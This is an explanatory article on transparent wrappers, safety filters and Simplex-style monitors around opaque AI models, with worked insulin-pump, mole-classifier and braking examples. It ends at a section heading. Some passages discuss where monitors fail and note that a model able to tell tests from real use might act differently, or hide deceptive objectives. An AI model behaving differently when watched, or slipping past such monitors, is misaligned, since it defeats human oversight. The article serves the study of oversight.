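# Transparent constraints and wrappers for monitoring opaque AI systems

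## What is a transparent wrapper around an opaque AI system?

A transparent wrapper is software or hardware, simple enough for people to read and check, that sits between an AI model and whatever the model can affect. The model may be a neural network that steers a car, recommends a drug dose or issues commands on a computer. The wrapper can work even if nobody knows how the model reached its output. It compares that output, or the situation around it, with rules that people wrote beforehand, then lets the output through, changes it, replaces it or reports it. Engineers' names for this arrangement include run time assurance, safety filter, safety cage and safety bag.

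A wrapper is built on the assumption that the model will make mistakes. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on building software that uses machine learning, advises developers to treat models as fundamentally unreliable components and then work out how the system can be safe anyway. A wrapper limits the effects of the model's mistakes without improving or explaining the model, and only in the respects that someone thought to specify.

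### The parts, with an example

An opaque model is one whose outputs people cannot trace to reasons they can check. Usually it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights that mean little to a human reader. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, also attributes opacity to a literacy gap, where the people a system affects lack the training to follow it, and to deliberate secrecy, as when a vendor invokes trade secrets. A wrapper can help with any of these because it doesn't need access to the model's internals. Kroll, in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that no software is truly inscrutable, since people can always study its design and purpose and its inputs, outputs and outcomes. That may not amount to understanding a large neural network, but inputs, outputs and outcomes are what a wrapper has to work with.

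Suppose a neural network controls an insulin pump. It receives a patient's blood glucose readings and proposes a dose of 9 units (the figures in this example are invented and have no medical authority). Insulin lowers blood glucose, and too much can leave a patient unconscious or dead, so a clinician has limited the pump to a total of 6 units over any four hours.

That limit is the specification, the explicit statement of what the system must or must not do. The monitor adds the proposed dose to the doses of the last four hours and compares the total with 6. If the monitor rejects the proposal, a simpler behaviour called the fallback can take over, such as a steady half unit an hour that the clinician chose in advance. The monitor and fallback are both transparent, meaning that people can read their rules and can predict, test or prove what they will do. Together they make up the wrapper.

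The general form of the wrapper comes from control engineering. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a function that takes the system's current state and the main controller's proposed input, and returns the input the system actually receives. The function must keep the system within its safety constraints and, subject to that, keep the actual input as close as possible to the proposed one. The definition does not depend on how the controller works, so the controller may be a neural network or a human pilot. Engineers can therefore replace the network with a newer one without repeating the proof about the wrapper.

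The wrapper guarantees that a patient using the pump receives at most 6 units in any four-hour window, whatever the network proposes. This holds only if the dose log is complete, the clock is right, and the motor delivers what the software commands. If the patient also injects by hand, for example, the log is incomplete because the pump doesn't record those units. Even when the guarantee holds, the patient may not be safe. The rule allows 5 units, which could harm someone who has skipped lunch, and it sets no minimum dose.

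### What happens to the nine units

Suppose the pump has delivered nothing in the last four hours. A wrapper that blocks the proposed dose respects the cap but delivers no insulin, even though the network presumably proposed it because the patient's blood glucose was high.

A wrapper that clips will deliver 6. If *d* stands for the units already given in the window, the calculation is:

delivered dose = max(0, min(proposed dose, 6 − *d*))

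With 2 units given an hour ago, the patient would get 4. Hobbs and colleagues call this hard clamping, which moves a value outside the limit to the boundary and leaves other values unchanged. They also describe smooth clamps, which bend values gradually towards the limit and so slightly alter some acceptable proposals too. A drawback of clipping is that it still acts on proposals that shouldn't be trusted. A proposal of 9 units may result from a fault, such as a broken sensor, and clipping then delivers the largest dose the rule permits.

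Handing over to the fallback avoids this, because the wrapper discards the 9 and starts the steady half unit an hour, which adds up to 2 units over the next four hours. But the fallback has to obey the cap too. If the patient has already had 6 units in the window, even another half unit would break it. According to Winther and Fredriksen (2025) in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, when safety depends on such a handover, engineers must show that the monitor detects the problem and transfers control before the system becomes unsafe, that the fallback can keep the system safe from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the fallback fail.

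If the wrapper only raises an alarm, the pump delivers all 9 units and a nurse gets a message. Here monitoring and constraining come apart. Monitoring means detecting and reporting; constraining means changing what happens. For Hobbs and colleagues, the ability to alter an unsafe input is the critical feature of run time assurance, so an alarm alone would not count. Yet alarms are common. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the runtime monitor in conventional safety-critical systems as something that often acts like an alarm. How much protection the nurse's message gives depends on whether the nurse reads it, believes it and can still do something. (An alarm that holds the dose until the nurse approves it is really a block with a human release.)

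A monitor can make two kinds of error: rejecting an acceptable action (a false alarm) or accepting an unacceptable one (a missed alarm). Designers can always eliminate missed alarms by making the monitor stricter. The 2023 paper describes the extreme case, in which the monitor warns about every input and the network under it is safe but performs badly. Similarly, a pump that never delivers insulin would comply with the cap but kill a patient who depends on it. A claim that a wrapper is safe therefore means little without some account of how often the wrapper interferes and how that affects people.

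### Where a wrapper can sit

An input check runs before the network does. It could catch a glucose reading that leaps from 6 to 25 millimoles per litre within a minute, which is faster than blood glucose can change. But it can't check the dose, so it will miss a proposal of 9 units based on a plausible reading. An input check provides evidence about whether the model is working in the conditions its designers intended. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, describe guards that check a machine-learned component for anomalies, which may indicate a failure or an unfamiliar environment. People often cannot write down what counts as familiar, however. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee* notes that where there are only samples and no safety specification, the monitor has to predict from the samples whether the current input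 is safe. Such a prediction is much less certain than a check that adds up doses.

An output check examines the AI's proposed action just before it takes effect. The insulin cap is one example, though it also needs a record of earlier doses, because a monitor that only compared each dose with 6 units would allow 5 units now and 5 more in an hour. Winther and Fredriksen point out that such a monitor must rely on a model of the system under control, since it contains no knowledge of the AI. It will also reject any output outside its bounds, even one that is better than the conventional answer. If this patient needed 9 units, the cap would block the network's correct dose.

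The monitor can also switch control between the network and a conventional controller, as in the Simplex architecture. It then tracks the state of the patient, aircraft or chemical plant, and doesn't have to check the network's individual proposals until that state approaches a limit. According to Winther and Fredriksen, this leaves the AI the most freedom because the wrapper intervenes at the last possible moment. This approach works only if the controlled system changes slowly enough for the monitor to switch in time. It is a poor fit for insulin because a dose keeps acting long after delivery, so by the time glucose readings fall, the excess is already in the body.

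For software agents, the wrapper is a gate that checks each command before it runs. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses commands, such as opening a file or changing a setting, and other software runs them. The gate can check the exact command and its arguments, but not the purpose behind them and often not their full effect. If a hospital agent can operate the pump, a gate that limits the dose command to 6 units will stop a 9-unit dose, but it will not stop a command that raises the pump's own limit to 12 unless somebody wrote a rule for that command as well.

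A wrapper can also be used during training. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and engineers can add a filter, often called a shield, that replaces forbidden actions during the trials. In a simulator, the filter receives thousands of bad proposals that will never reach a patient, but it receives no information about what happens after training. If the engineers then remove it, the network may well have learned to stay under 6 units, but nothing enforces the limit any more.

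Designers can combine these positions. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes an aviation design that pairs an input monitor with a safety monitor, which determines whether the aircraft will leave the clearance envelope for autonomous behaviour.

### Readable rules and readable mechanisms

"Transparent" can describe the rule, the mechanism that enforces it, or both, and people do not always specify which they mean. The insulin cap is transparent in both senses. A nurse can read the rule, and a programmer can read the few lines of code that enforce it and work out what they will do with any dose.

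Engineers could replace those lines with a second neural network, trained on examples to reject doses that break the hospital's written policy. Clinicians could still read the policy and argue about whether 6 is the right number. But nobody could trace a particular rejection to the policy, or prove that the second network would reject 9 units for every possible patient record. Filters for language models often pair a list of principles in plain English with a neural network that judges whether a text violates them. The principles are transparent but the network is not, so people have to test whether it follows them. Testing gives an error rate on the cases tried, which may be very low but is a different kind of assurance from the one that the few lines of code give.

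Conversely, a mechanism can be fully predictable even when no one can state the principle behind it. Suppose a statistical program produces a table with a maximum dose for each of 50,000 combinations of age, weight and glucose reading. A technician can look up exactly what the pump will allow for any patient, but no one may be able to explain why the table sets those limits.

### Early forms

Wrappers predate the neural networks they now surround. Part 7 of IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the safety of electronic control systems (2000), describes a technique called the safety bag, which is an external monitor on an independent computer, built to a different specification from the main one. Its only job is to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". The same document describes the recovery block, in which a program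 runs its main routine, tests the result and, if the test fails, undoes the side effects and runs an alternative. An early practical version of the wrapper was ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking system that controls railway signals and points. Alcatel Austria began work on it in 1985 and put the first one into operation in 1989. It used two channels of different design to guard against design faults. The car industry later adopted the idea as the safety cage. According to *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), Heckemann and colleagues argued that the simple cage could meet a demanding safety level while engineers developed the complex driving function to ordinary quality standards.

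Work on medical AI took a different approach. John Fox and Subrata Das published *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications* in 2000, and Fox's *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001) described it as combining software engineering with logic programming and AI planning. Their software made decisions in a readable way, so it was not a wrapper around an opaque model. Fox's *The CREDO stack* recounts that it generated treatment options, assembled arguments for and against each one, and let a doctor open any argument to see the evidence. Fox and Thomson's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* lists four approaches to making such software safe, one of which, "explicit hazard management" during operation, is closer to a wrapper. In *John Fox on AI safety* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from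 advanced AI, Fox complained that commercial tools had concentrated on winning customers and that safety "always takes a back seat".

MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) summarised the then-common view that safety-critical work should prefer methods people can inspect, such as logical rules, even though the most capable methods tended to be the least transparent. It also questioned whether this advice holds for large systems, since 200 rules may be easy to read but 100,000 may not be. In the online discussion, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, one reader suggested aiming for designs that are easy to validate, since verifying that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it. Another said they had never seen a software system that was as easy to verify as to build. The second reader may be right about whole systems, but the insulin cap supports the first, because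 comparing four hours of doses with the number 6 is much easier than working out the right dose for a patient.

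## How does constraining an opaque model differ from explaining it, and why prefer it?

Suppose a neural network labels a photographed mole malignant. The patient wants to know whether she has cancer and her dermatologist wants to know whether to operate, but neither can tell why the network produced that label. The clinic could ask for an explanation of the label, replace the network with a model that people can read, use a readable model for some cases, or put a wrapper around the network. These options answer different questions and require the clinic to trust different things, though discussions of opaque AI often treat them as competing solutions to one problem.

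### Four responses to one diagnosis

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision that a separate method produces afterwards. LIME, a widely used method, repeatedly alters parts of the photograph, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The dermatologist might then see the mole's ragged lower edge highlighted. She would know which parts of the photograph influenced the label, provided the simple model behaves like the network on similar photographs. She still wouldn't know whether the mole is malignant, or whether the edge of the next patient's mole will influence its label.

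An inherently interpretable replacement might be a scorecard that gives two points for an irregular border, one for more than one colour and one for a diameter over 6 millimetres, with a referral at three points (the example is invented). The points explain each label exactly, because the model produces the label by adding them up. The clinic has to trust whoever judges the border and the studies behind the points. The scorecard doesn't show how many cancers it misses that a network would have caught.

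In a hybrid, a readable model decides the cases it can handle and the network decides the rest. For example, a rule might label any mole benign if it is under 3 millimetres wide and hasn't changed in five years. A patient with such a mole gets a complete explanation. If a patient has a large mole that has grown, her photograph goes to the network, and she gets a label without an explanation. The clinic must therefore trust both the rule and the network, and the labels it can't explain are probably those for the difficult cases.

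A wrapper limits what can follow from the network's label without changing the label itself. The clinic could program its booking system to reject blurred photographs, send every patient with a "malignant" label for a biopsy, and refuse any order for surgery that lacks a laboratory report. These rules guarantee that no patient has surgery based on the network's label alone, however bad the network is, as long as surgeons take orders only from the booking system and the laboratory's reports are genuine. But the rules don't explain why the network labeled a particular mole malignant. They also don't help a patient whose cancer the network labels benign, because a missed cancer never produces an order for surgery.

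### Rudin's case against explaining

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against post hoc explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued that explaining opaque models, rather than building interpretable ones, perpetuates bad practice and may do catastrophic harm. She counts a model as a black box if its formula is too complicated to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. In slides from 2021, she cites the case of Glenn Rodriguez, who was refused parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. She notes that a typing error in such a score can keep someone in prison for years. With a public scorecard, Rodriguez or his lawyer could have recalculated the score.

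In a talk with the same title, Rudin (2020) objects that explanations are unreliable and can mislead. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, says this is because an explainer only approximates the model and takes no part in the decision. If LIME's simple model matched the network on every photograph, the clinic could use it instead of the network. Otherwise, some explanations are wrong, and the dermatologist has no easy way to tell which. Rafique, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency Promotion with Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, also report that different explainers can give different accounts of one prediction, and that LIME can give very different accounts of two nearly identical cases. Slack and colleagues showed that the owner of a biased model can make LIME, and a similar method called SHAP, produce whatever explanation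 the owner wants.

Rudin argues that people can usually do without the opaque model. In the journal version of the paper, she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. As Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) summarise part of her reasoning in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, a limited set of training data usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, so there is a good chance that at least one is readable. COMPAS fits this pattern. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, cite research in which it predicted reoffending no better than a model with two features. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box.

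The replies mostly criticize this alternative. *No silver bullet* disputes that people can simply read explanations off an interpretable model. Suppose a decision tree tests whether a mole is wider than 6 millimetres and then whether it has grown, and labels every growing mole malignant whatever its width. Anyone who follows the tree's path for a growing mole will report two reasons, though the width made no difference. Software can remove such redundant reasons, and does so quickly for decision trees. The correction is fair, but it doesn't make explanations of a neural network any more trustworthy.

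A more serious reply is that readable models don't work well for some problems. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* takes this view, citing an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, opaque or not. *Stop comparing spells*, which defends interpretable methods in medicine, illustrates the difficulty with a hypothetical readable model that detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one that detects 85%. Among 1,000 patients about to have an arrest, the opaque model would catch 100 more. (The comparison leaves out false alarms, and a model can always detect more arrests by raising the alarm more often.) The paper's first answer is that such gaps often come from too little effort on the readable model, since black boxes are quicker to develop.

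Whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones has to be settled task by task. Rafique and colleagues found that standard decision trees and linear models lost about 10% of accuracy compared with opaque models on three of their four datasets. This is evidence against the claim that accuracy never suffers, although Rudin could answer that nobody had built the best possible readable model for those three. Her objection to explanations doesn't apply to the clinic's wrapper, which makes no claim about the network's reasons. But if a scorecard finds as many cancers as the network with no more false alarms, the clinic doesn't need the network.

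### Hybrids, and a different kind of "wrapper"

The hybrid models test how much of a task people can take away from an opaque model before accuracy drops. Wang's version uses two short sets of rules. If a case fits a rule in the positive set, the answer is yes. Otherwise, if it fits a rule in the negative set, the answer is no, and any case that fits neither goes to the opaque model. A search program picks the rules that minimise

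error + θ₁ × (number of rules) − θ₂ × (share of cases the rules decide)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are weights that the user chooses. A higher θ₁ gives fewer rules. A higher θ₂ hands more cases to the rules, even if some accuracy goes with them.

Wang then looked for the largest share of cases that rules could decide without lowering overall accuracy. The ranges below cover three types of opaque model, except for the restaurant reviews, where Wang used a single neural network.

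| Prediction task in Wang's tests | Accuracy of the opaque models | Share decided by rules at no loss |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of violence on juveniles | 90–91% | 61–82% |
| Credit card default | 82% | 89–91% |
| Reoffending after prison | 69–74% | 65–82% |
| Hospital readmission of diabetes patients | 64% | 10–26% |
| Positive or negative Yelp reviews | 76% | 43% |

No model on the first four tasks needed more than five rules. For the juveniles, one rule built from three survey answers decided 78% of cases. The diabetes result shows that the saving is far from guaranteed. "No loss" also refers to total accuracy, so the rules may well be wrong about some individuals the opaque model would have got right.

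Accuracy fell sharply when Wang used rules to decide most cases. A neural network predicted whether an online appeal for medical costs would fail with 96% accuracy, using a week of data on donations and views. A hybrid model was 77% accurate when it decided 82% of cases with rules that used only information available at launch. Part of the drop comes from the missing week of data. One of the rules predicts failure for any appeal launched in June. The records stopped in June 2018, so the rule may partly reflect appeals that hadn't finished. A reader can spot and question a rule like that, which is hard to do with a pattern inside a neural network.

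The linear competitors of Rafique and colleagues extend the idea to more than two answers. Each possible answer has its own linear model, a weighted sum of the case's features, and the models bid for the case with their scores. Answer *k* wins if

score of *k* − score of *j* ≥ θₖ for every other answer *j*

and if no answer wins by its required margin, the opaque model decides. On a survey of illness among young children in India, with five possible answers, the opaque model alone reached 66.0% accuracy. The hybrid reached 66.4%, with the linear models deciding 77.7% of the cases. The same study asked people how much accuracy they would give up for a readable model. Of the 61 who passed a comprehension test, the largest group would accept a loss of at most 5%. The question concerned predicting which customers a company would keep, so it says little about what patients or prisoners would accept.

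These hybrids are borderline cases of a wrapper. A transparent component stands in front of the opaque model and guarantees that any case matching a rule gets that rule's answer, but it never checks what the opaque model does with the remaining cases. If the network handles 18% of the appeals, its answers to those are unconstrained.

"Wrapper boxes" are further away still, despite the name. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a neural network as usual, extract the internal numbers it computes for each text just before its answer, and feed them to a simple classifier such as nearest neighbours, which finds the training examples most similar to the new text and takes a majority vote of their labels. On two language tasks, including toxic speech detection, the simple classifiers' accuracy differed significantly from the original network's in 12% to 27% of comparisons, and some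 of those differences favoured the simple classifier.

In the mole example, the dermatologist would see the training photographs that decided the label, perhaps nine of them, and could object that two are labeled with the wrong diagnosis. This explanation is faithful to the vote, but as Su and colleagues stress, it doesn't describe how the original network would have decided. Nobody can say why the network's internal numbers make those nine photographs similar to this one. A wrapper box therefore replaces the last step of an opaque model with a readable one, but it doesn't limit what the answer can be or what people do with it.

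### Envelopes

The philosophical case for constraint borrows the term "envelope" from robotics, where it means the space a robot's arm can reach. Factories mark this space on the floor so that people stay out. The philosopher of information Luciano Floridi uses the idea to explain why some machines succeed. A dishwasher works because engineers built a closed box around a simple mechanism, whereas a humanoid robot washing dishes at a sink would have to tell plates from tablet computers.

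*AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) turns Floridi's account of success into a test of acceptability. Robbins holds that people may use an opaque system if they know enough about it to put it in a suitable envelope. They need to know its training data, inputs, function, possible outputs and boundaries, meaning the situations it will meet. The mole classifier, his own example, was trained on photographs of moles, takes photographs of moles as input, and can only output "malignant" or "not malignant". Robbins sees no problem if it outperforms dermatologists without giving reasons. He adds that it may work well precisely because it doesn't use reasons that people could put into words, so requiring such reasons could make it worse.

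An AI system with unlimited inputs can still be safe if its outputs are harmless. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can only produce legal moves, so it would do no harm even if someone fed it live video from security cameras. Unlimited inputs are more dangerous in a driverless car, whose outputs can kill people.

Robbins also discusses software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. A false alarm may send an ambulance unnecessarily. A missed arrest, he says, leaves the caller no worse off than without the software. But this is true only if operators keep listening as carefully as before. If they come to rely on the software, they may stop asking the questions that would have revealed the arrest, and a miss would then leave the caller worse off. So knowing a system's outputs isn't enough without knowing how people will respond to them.

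An envelope is broader than a wrapper because it includes decisions that no program can make about where to install a system and whether to use it at all. A wrapper can enforce the parts of an envelope that software can check, for example by rejecting a photograph that isn't of a mole.

### The cost of checking

A wrapper also has the practical advantage that its proof remains valid when the model changes, as the definition by Hobbs and colleagues implies. Checking the proof gets no harder as models grow, because the effort depends on the rules and the part of the world they describe. If the clinic replaces a network of 10 million weights with one of 10 billion, the rule that surgery requires a laboratory report stays the same length and is no harder to test. But explanations of the old network may no longer apply, because the new one may use different features of the photograph.

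The argument applies only to the guarantee. After each update, the clinic still has to measure how many cancers the network misses and how many healthy patients it sends for biopsies. Some input checks also have to change with the model. For example, a wrapper that rejects photographs unlike those in the training data needs a new check when that data changes. A check can also be hard to build even if it ignores the network. A rule about laboratory reports needs a few lines of code, but a rule that keeps a car from hitting anyone needs a model of how cars and pedestrians move.

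### The open-box fallacy

Konrad and colleagues apply similar reasoning to who should permit an AI system to operate. They accept that studying a model's internal mechanisms can provide important evidence, but consider it a fallacy to make that evidence the deciding condition for deployment. Understanding the mechanism isn't necessary where people can check the outputs independently, and it isn't sufficient because even a perfectly understood model may have no one to monitor it, answer for it or switch it off.

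Their evidence for the second point includes a clinical study by Basu and colleagues. Information about hazards was much easier to detect in a language model's internal representations than in its responses, with a gap of 53 percentage points. The researchers could detect the information but couldn't get the model to use it. This is one study of current methods, and better methods might close the gap. It does show that people can understand something about a model without being able to control it. A wrapper depends on the reverse also being possible, since it gives some control without understanding.

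Konrad and colleagues also compare AI with human experts. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without knowing how her brain works. It relies on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring of results, liability and the power to withdraw her licence. The comparison has weak spots. Liability works partly through fear of the penalty, which a network doesn't feel, so the penalty has to fall on whoever deploys it. Konrad and colleagues do require a named organisation to be responsible. An AI's track record is also harder to interpret, because a model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in the two. They cite work in which one language model could often tell the difference, nearly as well as people could.

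The safeguards may also be missing in practice. A 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration found that only 62, or 9%, had documents describing a forward-looking study of the device's performance after release. Konrad and colleagues treat this as a reason to build the missing monitoring, though a sceptic could equally take it as a reason not to rely on institutions yet.

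They propose licensing each use of a model rather than the model in general, because ability varies sharply between similar tasks. In one experiment, AI helped management consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve a task beyond its abilities. So approval to use a model on mole photographs taken in a clinic wouldn't extend to photographs taken at home with a phone. To be authorised, each use would need a defined scope, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible party, a route of appeal and a procedure for withdrawal. A wrapper can enforce the scope, perform some of the checks and keep a log for the monitoring, but people have to supply the rest.

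Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to find out whether it has hidden, deceptive objectives, and that such evidence is necessary wherever nothing else is reliable.

### Envelopment in a government office

Asatiani and colleagues studied how the Danish Business Authority uses opaque models. The authority, which has about 700 employees, keeps the register of Danish companies and checks their filings for mistakes and fraud. The researchers interviewed its staff between 2018 and 2020 and examined eight AI projects. They recognised most of Robbins's theory in the staff's work, although the staff hadn't set out to apply it.

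One project used a neural network to decide whether a document was signed. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, the network classified the picture as a signed document. The agency then put a filter in front of the network that let through only pictures of paper documents. It also did not allow any model to keep learning on its own while in use. Instead, data scientists and case workers retrained the models periodically, and case workers could change a model's threshold or mute it.

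A case worker made the final check for every model that affected the public. One data scientist said this made a neural network acceptable for detecting signatures, because if a company asks how the agency knows its document is unsigned, the case worker can reply, "I have looked at the document. It is not signed." That reason is true and complete without any reference to the network.

That reason is good only if the case worker did look. A team leader told the researchers that once a human is involved, the law requires the agency to present only that human's decision in court. An official who routinely accepts the network's output would be giving the court a reason that played no part in the outcome. The study doesn't establish how often that happened, since it relied on interviews, documents and observation and couldn't follow the long-term effects. The agency also funded half of one author's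 doctorate. The study does establish that a public body found this arrangement workable and still wanted explanations, as several of its staff said. Asatiani and colleagues advise organisations to look hard for an interpretable model before they envelop an opaque one.

### When people are owed reasons

The signature project worked because anyone can check for a signature by looking. A biopsy can likewise check the label on a mole. A bank that refuses a loan cannot check its decision this way, because it will never find out whether the applicant would have repaid. The applicant can examine only the reasoning, and *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* treats the ability to explain a decision's rationale as the key to challenging it.

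Robbins grants that people refused a loan, given a prison sentence or placed on a no-fly list deserve reasons, but he thinks opaque algorithms shouldn't make such decisions at all. He would rather ask which decisions an opaque system may make than how to make it explainable. US credit law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. According to Konrad and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that this duty applies equally when lenders use black-box algorithms. The bureau later withdrew that guidance, but the legal requirement remains.

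A wrapper can give true reasons for its own refusals. If a readable rule rejects any applicant whose debts exceed half their income, those debts are the actual reason for the rejection. But when the network refuses an applicant and the wrapper lets the refusal through, the wrapper can't give a reason. A bank could avoid this by letting the network approve loans but never refuse them, and sending all other applications to a loan officer who must write down reasons. This has the same weakness as in Denmark, because the officer will know that the network did not approve the application.

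Post hoc methods are also useful here. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* describes measures of how much each variable contributed to a refusal, and methods that find borderline cases to show how close the applicant came. The bank can test some explanations directly. If it tells an applicant that an extra £3,000 of income would have changed the result, anyone with access to the model can enter the higher income and check. Such an explanation doesn't reveal the model's reasoning, but unlike many heatmaps, it is either true or false.

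Which explanation counts as adequate depends on who is asking. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, argues that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person and what that person knows. A bank teller needs to know what to type in and which result to pass on. An engineer who wants to improve the system needs to know about its internal variables, and a regulator wants to know whether it discriminates. A wrapper could satisfy the regulator on one point, for instance by proving that the network never receives an applicant's religion, and leave the applicant with nothing. (The regulator might not be satisfied for long, because a home address can reveal a good deal about religion.)

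### Failures that nobody thought to specify

A wrapper enforces the rules its designers wrote, so it will miss failures they did not anticipate. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did very well at first, but much worse on images from elsewhere. The network had learned to recognise a particular X-ray machine, which an intensive care unit used mostly on very ill patients. A wrapper that checked for a sharp, correctly labelled chest X-ray would have accepted all of those images.

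A test on outside data exposed the failure here, and the hospital could have withdrawn the network on that result without knowing the cause. Catching the failure therefore did not require an explanation, although people sometimes use such cases to argue that opaque models must be explainable. Knowing the cause did matter for the repair. Once people know that the network responds to the machine, they can remove the identifying marks from the images or keep the network out of hospitals where one machine serves the sickest patients. Looking into a model can thus supply a rule that nobody would have written otherwise.

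### Envelopes that are unjust or too expensive

Robbins acknowledges that an envelope can itself be wrong. A full envelope for driverless cars would mean roads that transmit signals to the cars, with no cyclists, pedestrians or human drivers. People who couldn't afford a new car would be left with the old roads while the money went to the new ones. He concludes that using a machine is unethical if its envelope is too difficult to build, and he applies this to the driverless cars of 2019. He attributes to Elon Musk the reply that delay will lead to more deaths if the cars would eventually be safer than human drivers. Robbins's choice between a complete envelope and none also seems too stark. A manufacturer could restrict its cars to recent roads in clear weather, which would leave some risk but much less than no restriction.

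Even a simple envelope can be unjust. Robbins notes that developers trained mole classifiers mostly on photographs of fair-skinned patients, and that the classifiers do poorly on darker skin. An envelope could therefore reject photographs of dark skin and send those patients to a dermatologist. That would prevent wrong labels, but fair-skinned patients would get an instant answer while everyone else waited for an appointment. Although the rule is readable and correct, the clinic should still get better training data. Robbins says much the same of predictive policing software trained on racially biased records. He wants developers to fix the data if they can, rather than build an envelope around the bias.

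### Using them together

The clinic would do best to start with the scorecard, because if it performs as well as the network, every patient gets an exact reason and there is much less to guard against. If the network finds clearly more cancers, the clinic has grounds to use it behind a wrapper. Requiring a biopsy then provides some of what people hoped explanation would provide, because the reason for surgery becomes the laboratory's finding, which a pathologist can show the patient. A hybrid could still use a rule for the small, unchanged moles, where that is probably good enough.

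Post hoc explanation is most useful to the people who build and maintain this arrangement. Suppose LIME keeps highlighting a ruler that doctors place beside moles that worry them. The highlighting may be misleading, so the staff can test it by photographing the same moles with and without the ruler and checking whether the labels change. If they do, the wrapper can crop every photograph to the mole before the network receives it. The staff should then measure the network's accuracy again, since the ruler may have been the only reason it beat the scorecard.

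## How can a simple checker keep an unverified controller safe?

A clinic can check an order for surgery once, by seeing whether it has a laboratory report. The commands of a network that drives a car are harder to check, because a crash can become unavoidable before it happens. At 20 metres per second, a car 30 metres from a wall may already be unable to stop. For each command, the monitor therefore has to work out whether the car could still avoid a crash after carrying it out.

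### The Simplex architecture

The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Sha and colleagues developed. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe its three parts. The advanced controller, here a neural network, performs the task well, but nobody has verified it. The baseline controller is a simpler fallback, and engineers have proved that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in time. The decision module is the monitor that chooses between them. At every time step, perhaps ten times a second, the wrapper goes through the same routine:

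1. It measures the state of the machine, such as its position and speed.
2. It receives the network's proposed command.
3. It predicts the state one step later if the machine carries out that command.
4. If the baseline controller could still keep the machine safe from the predicted state, the wrapper passes the command on. Otherwise it discards the command, and the baseline controller takes over.

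Phan and colleagues call a command unrecoverable if it would leave the machine in a state from which the baseline controller can't guarantee safety. If the machine behaves deterministically, a simulation is enough to find such commands. If it doesn't, the wrapper can compute every state the machine might reach within one step and reject the command unless the baseline controller can guarantee safety from every one of them.

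In the original design, the baseline controller stayed in control until a person re-enabled the network. Hobbs and colleagues call a wrapper latched if it keeps control until a release condition is met, and unlatched if it returns control as soon as the state is acceptable again.

### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is at distance *d* from a wall and driving straight towards it at speed *v*. Its brakes can slow it by at most *a* = 5 m/s². The only rule is that the car must not hit the wall.

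The constraint set contains every state that satisfies the rule at this moment, which here means every combination of distance and speed with *d* ≥ 0. A monitor that only checked whether the car was in this set could not prevent a crash. At 30 metres and 20 m/s the car is in the set, but it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even with full braking.

The monitor has to compare the distance with the stopping distance, which is *v*²/(2*a*). The difference is the car's margin:

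*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

The safe set contains the states with *h* ≥ 0, from which the car can still stop. If the car brakes fully from any of these states, *h* stays constant until the car stops, so the car never leaves the set. Control engineers call a set forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

The safe set depends on the fallback as well as on the car. When the car is 60 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, its stopping distance is 40 metres and *h* is 20 metres. If the fallback braked at only 2 m/s², perhaps for the passengers' comfort, the car would need 100 metres to stop, and the same state would lie outside the safe set. In this example, full braking gives the largest possible safe set, because a car that can't steer has no better way to avoid the wall.

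Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 60 metres of room ahead, and the network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s². A Simplex wrapper that checks every 0.1 seconds predicts that by the next check the car will be moving at 20.2 m/s with 57.99 metres left. The car would then need 40.8 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 17.2 metres, so the wrapper passes the command on.

If the network keeps proposing the same acceleration, the wrapper accepts it for 0.6 seconds. By then the car is 47.6 metres from the wall at 21.2 m/s, with 2.7 metres of margin. One more step of acceleration would make the margin negative, so the wrapper rejects the command and applies full braking. A latched wrapper then stops the car 2.7 metres from the wall.

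### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

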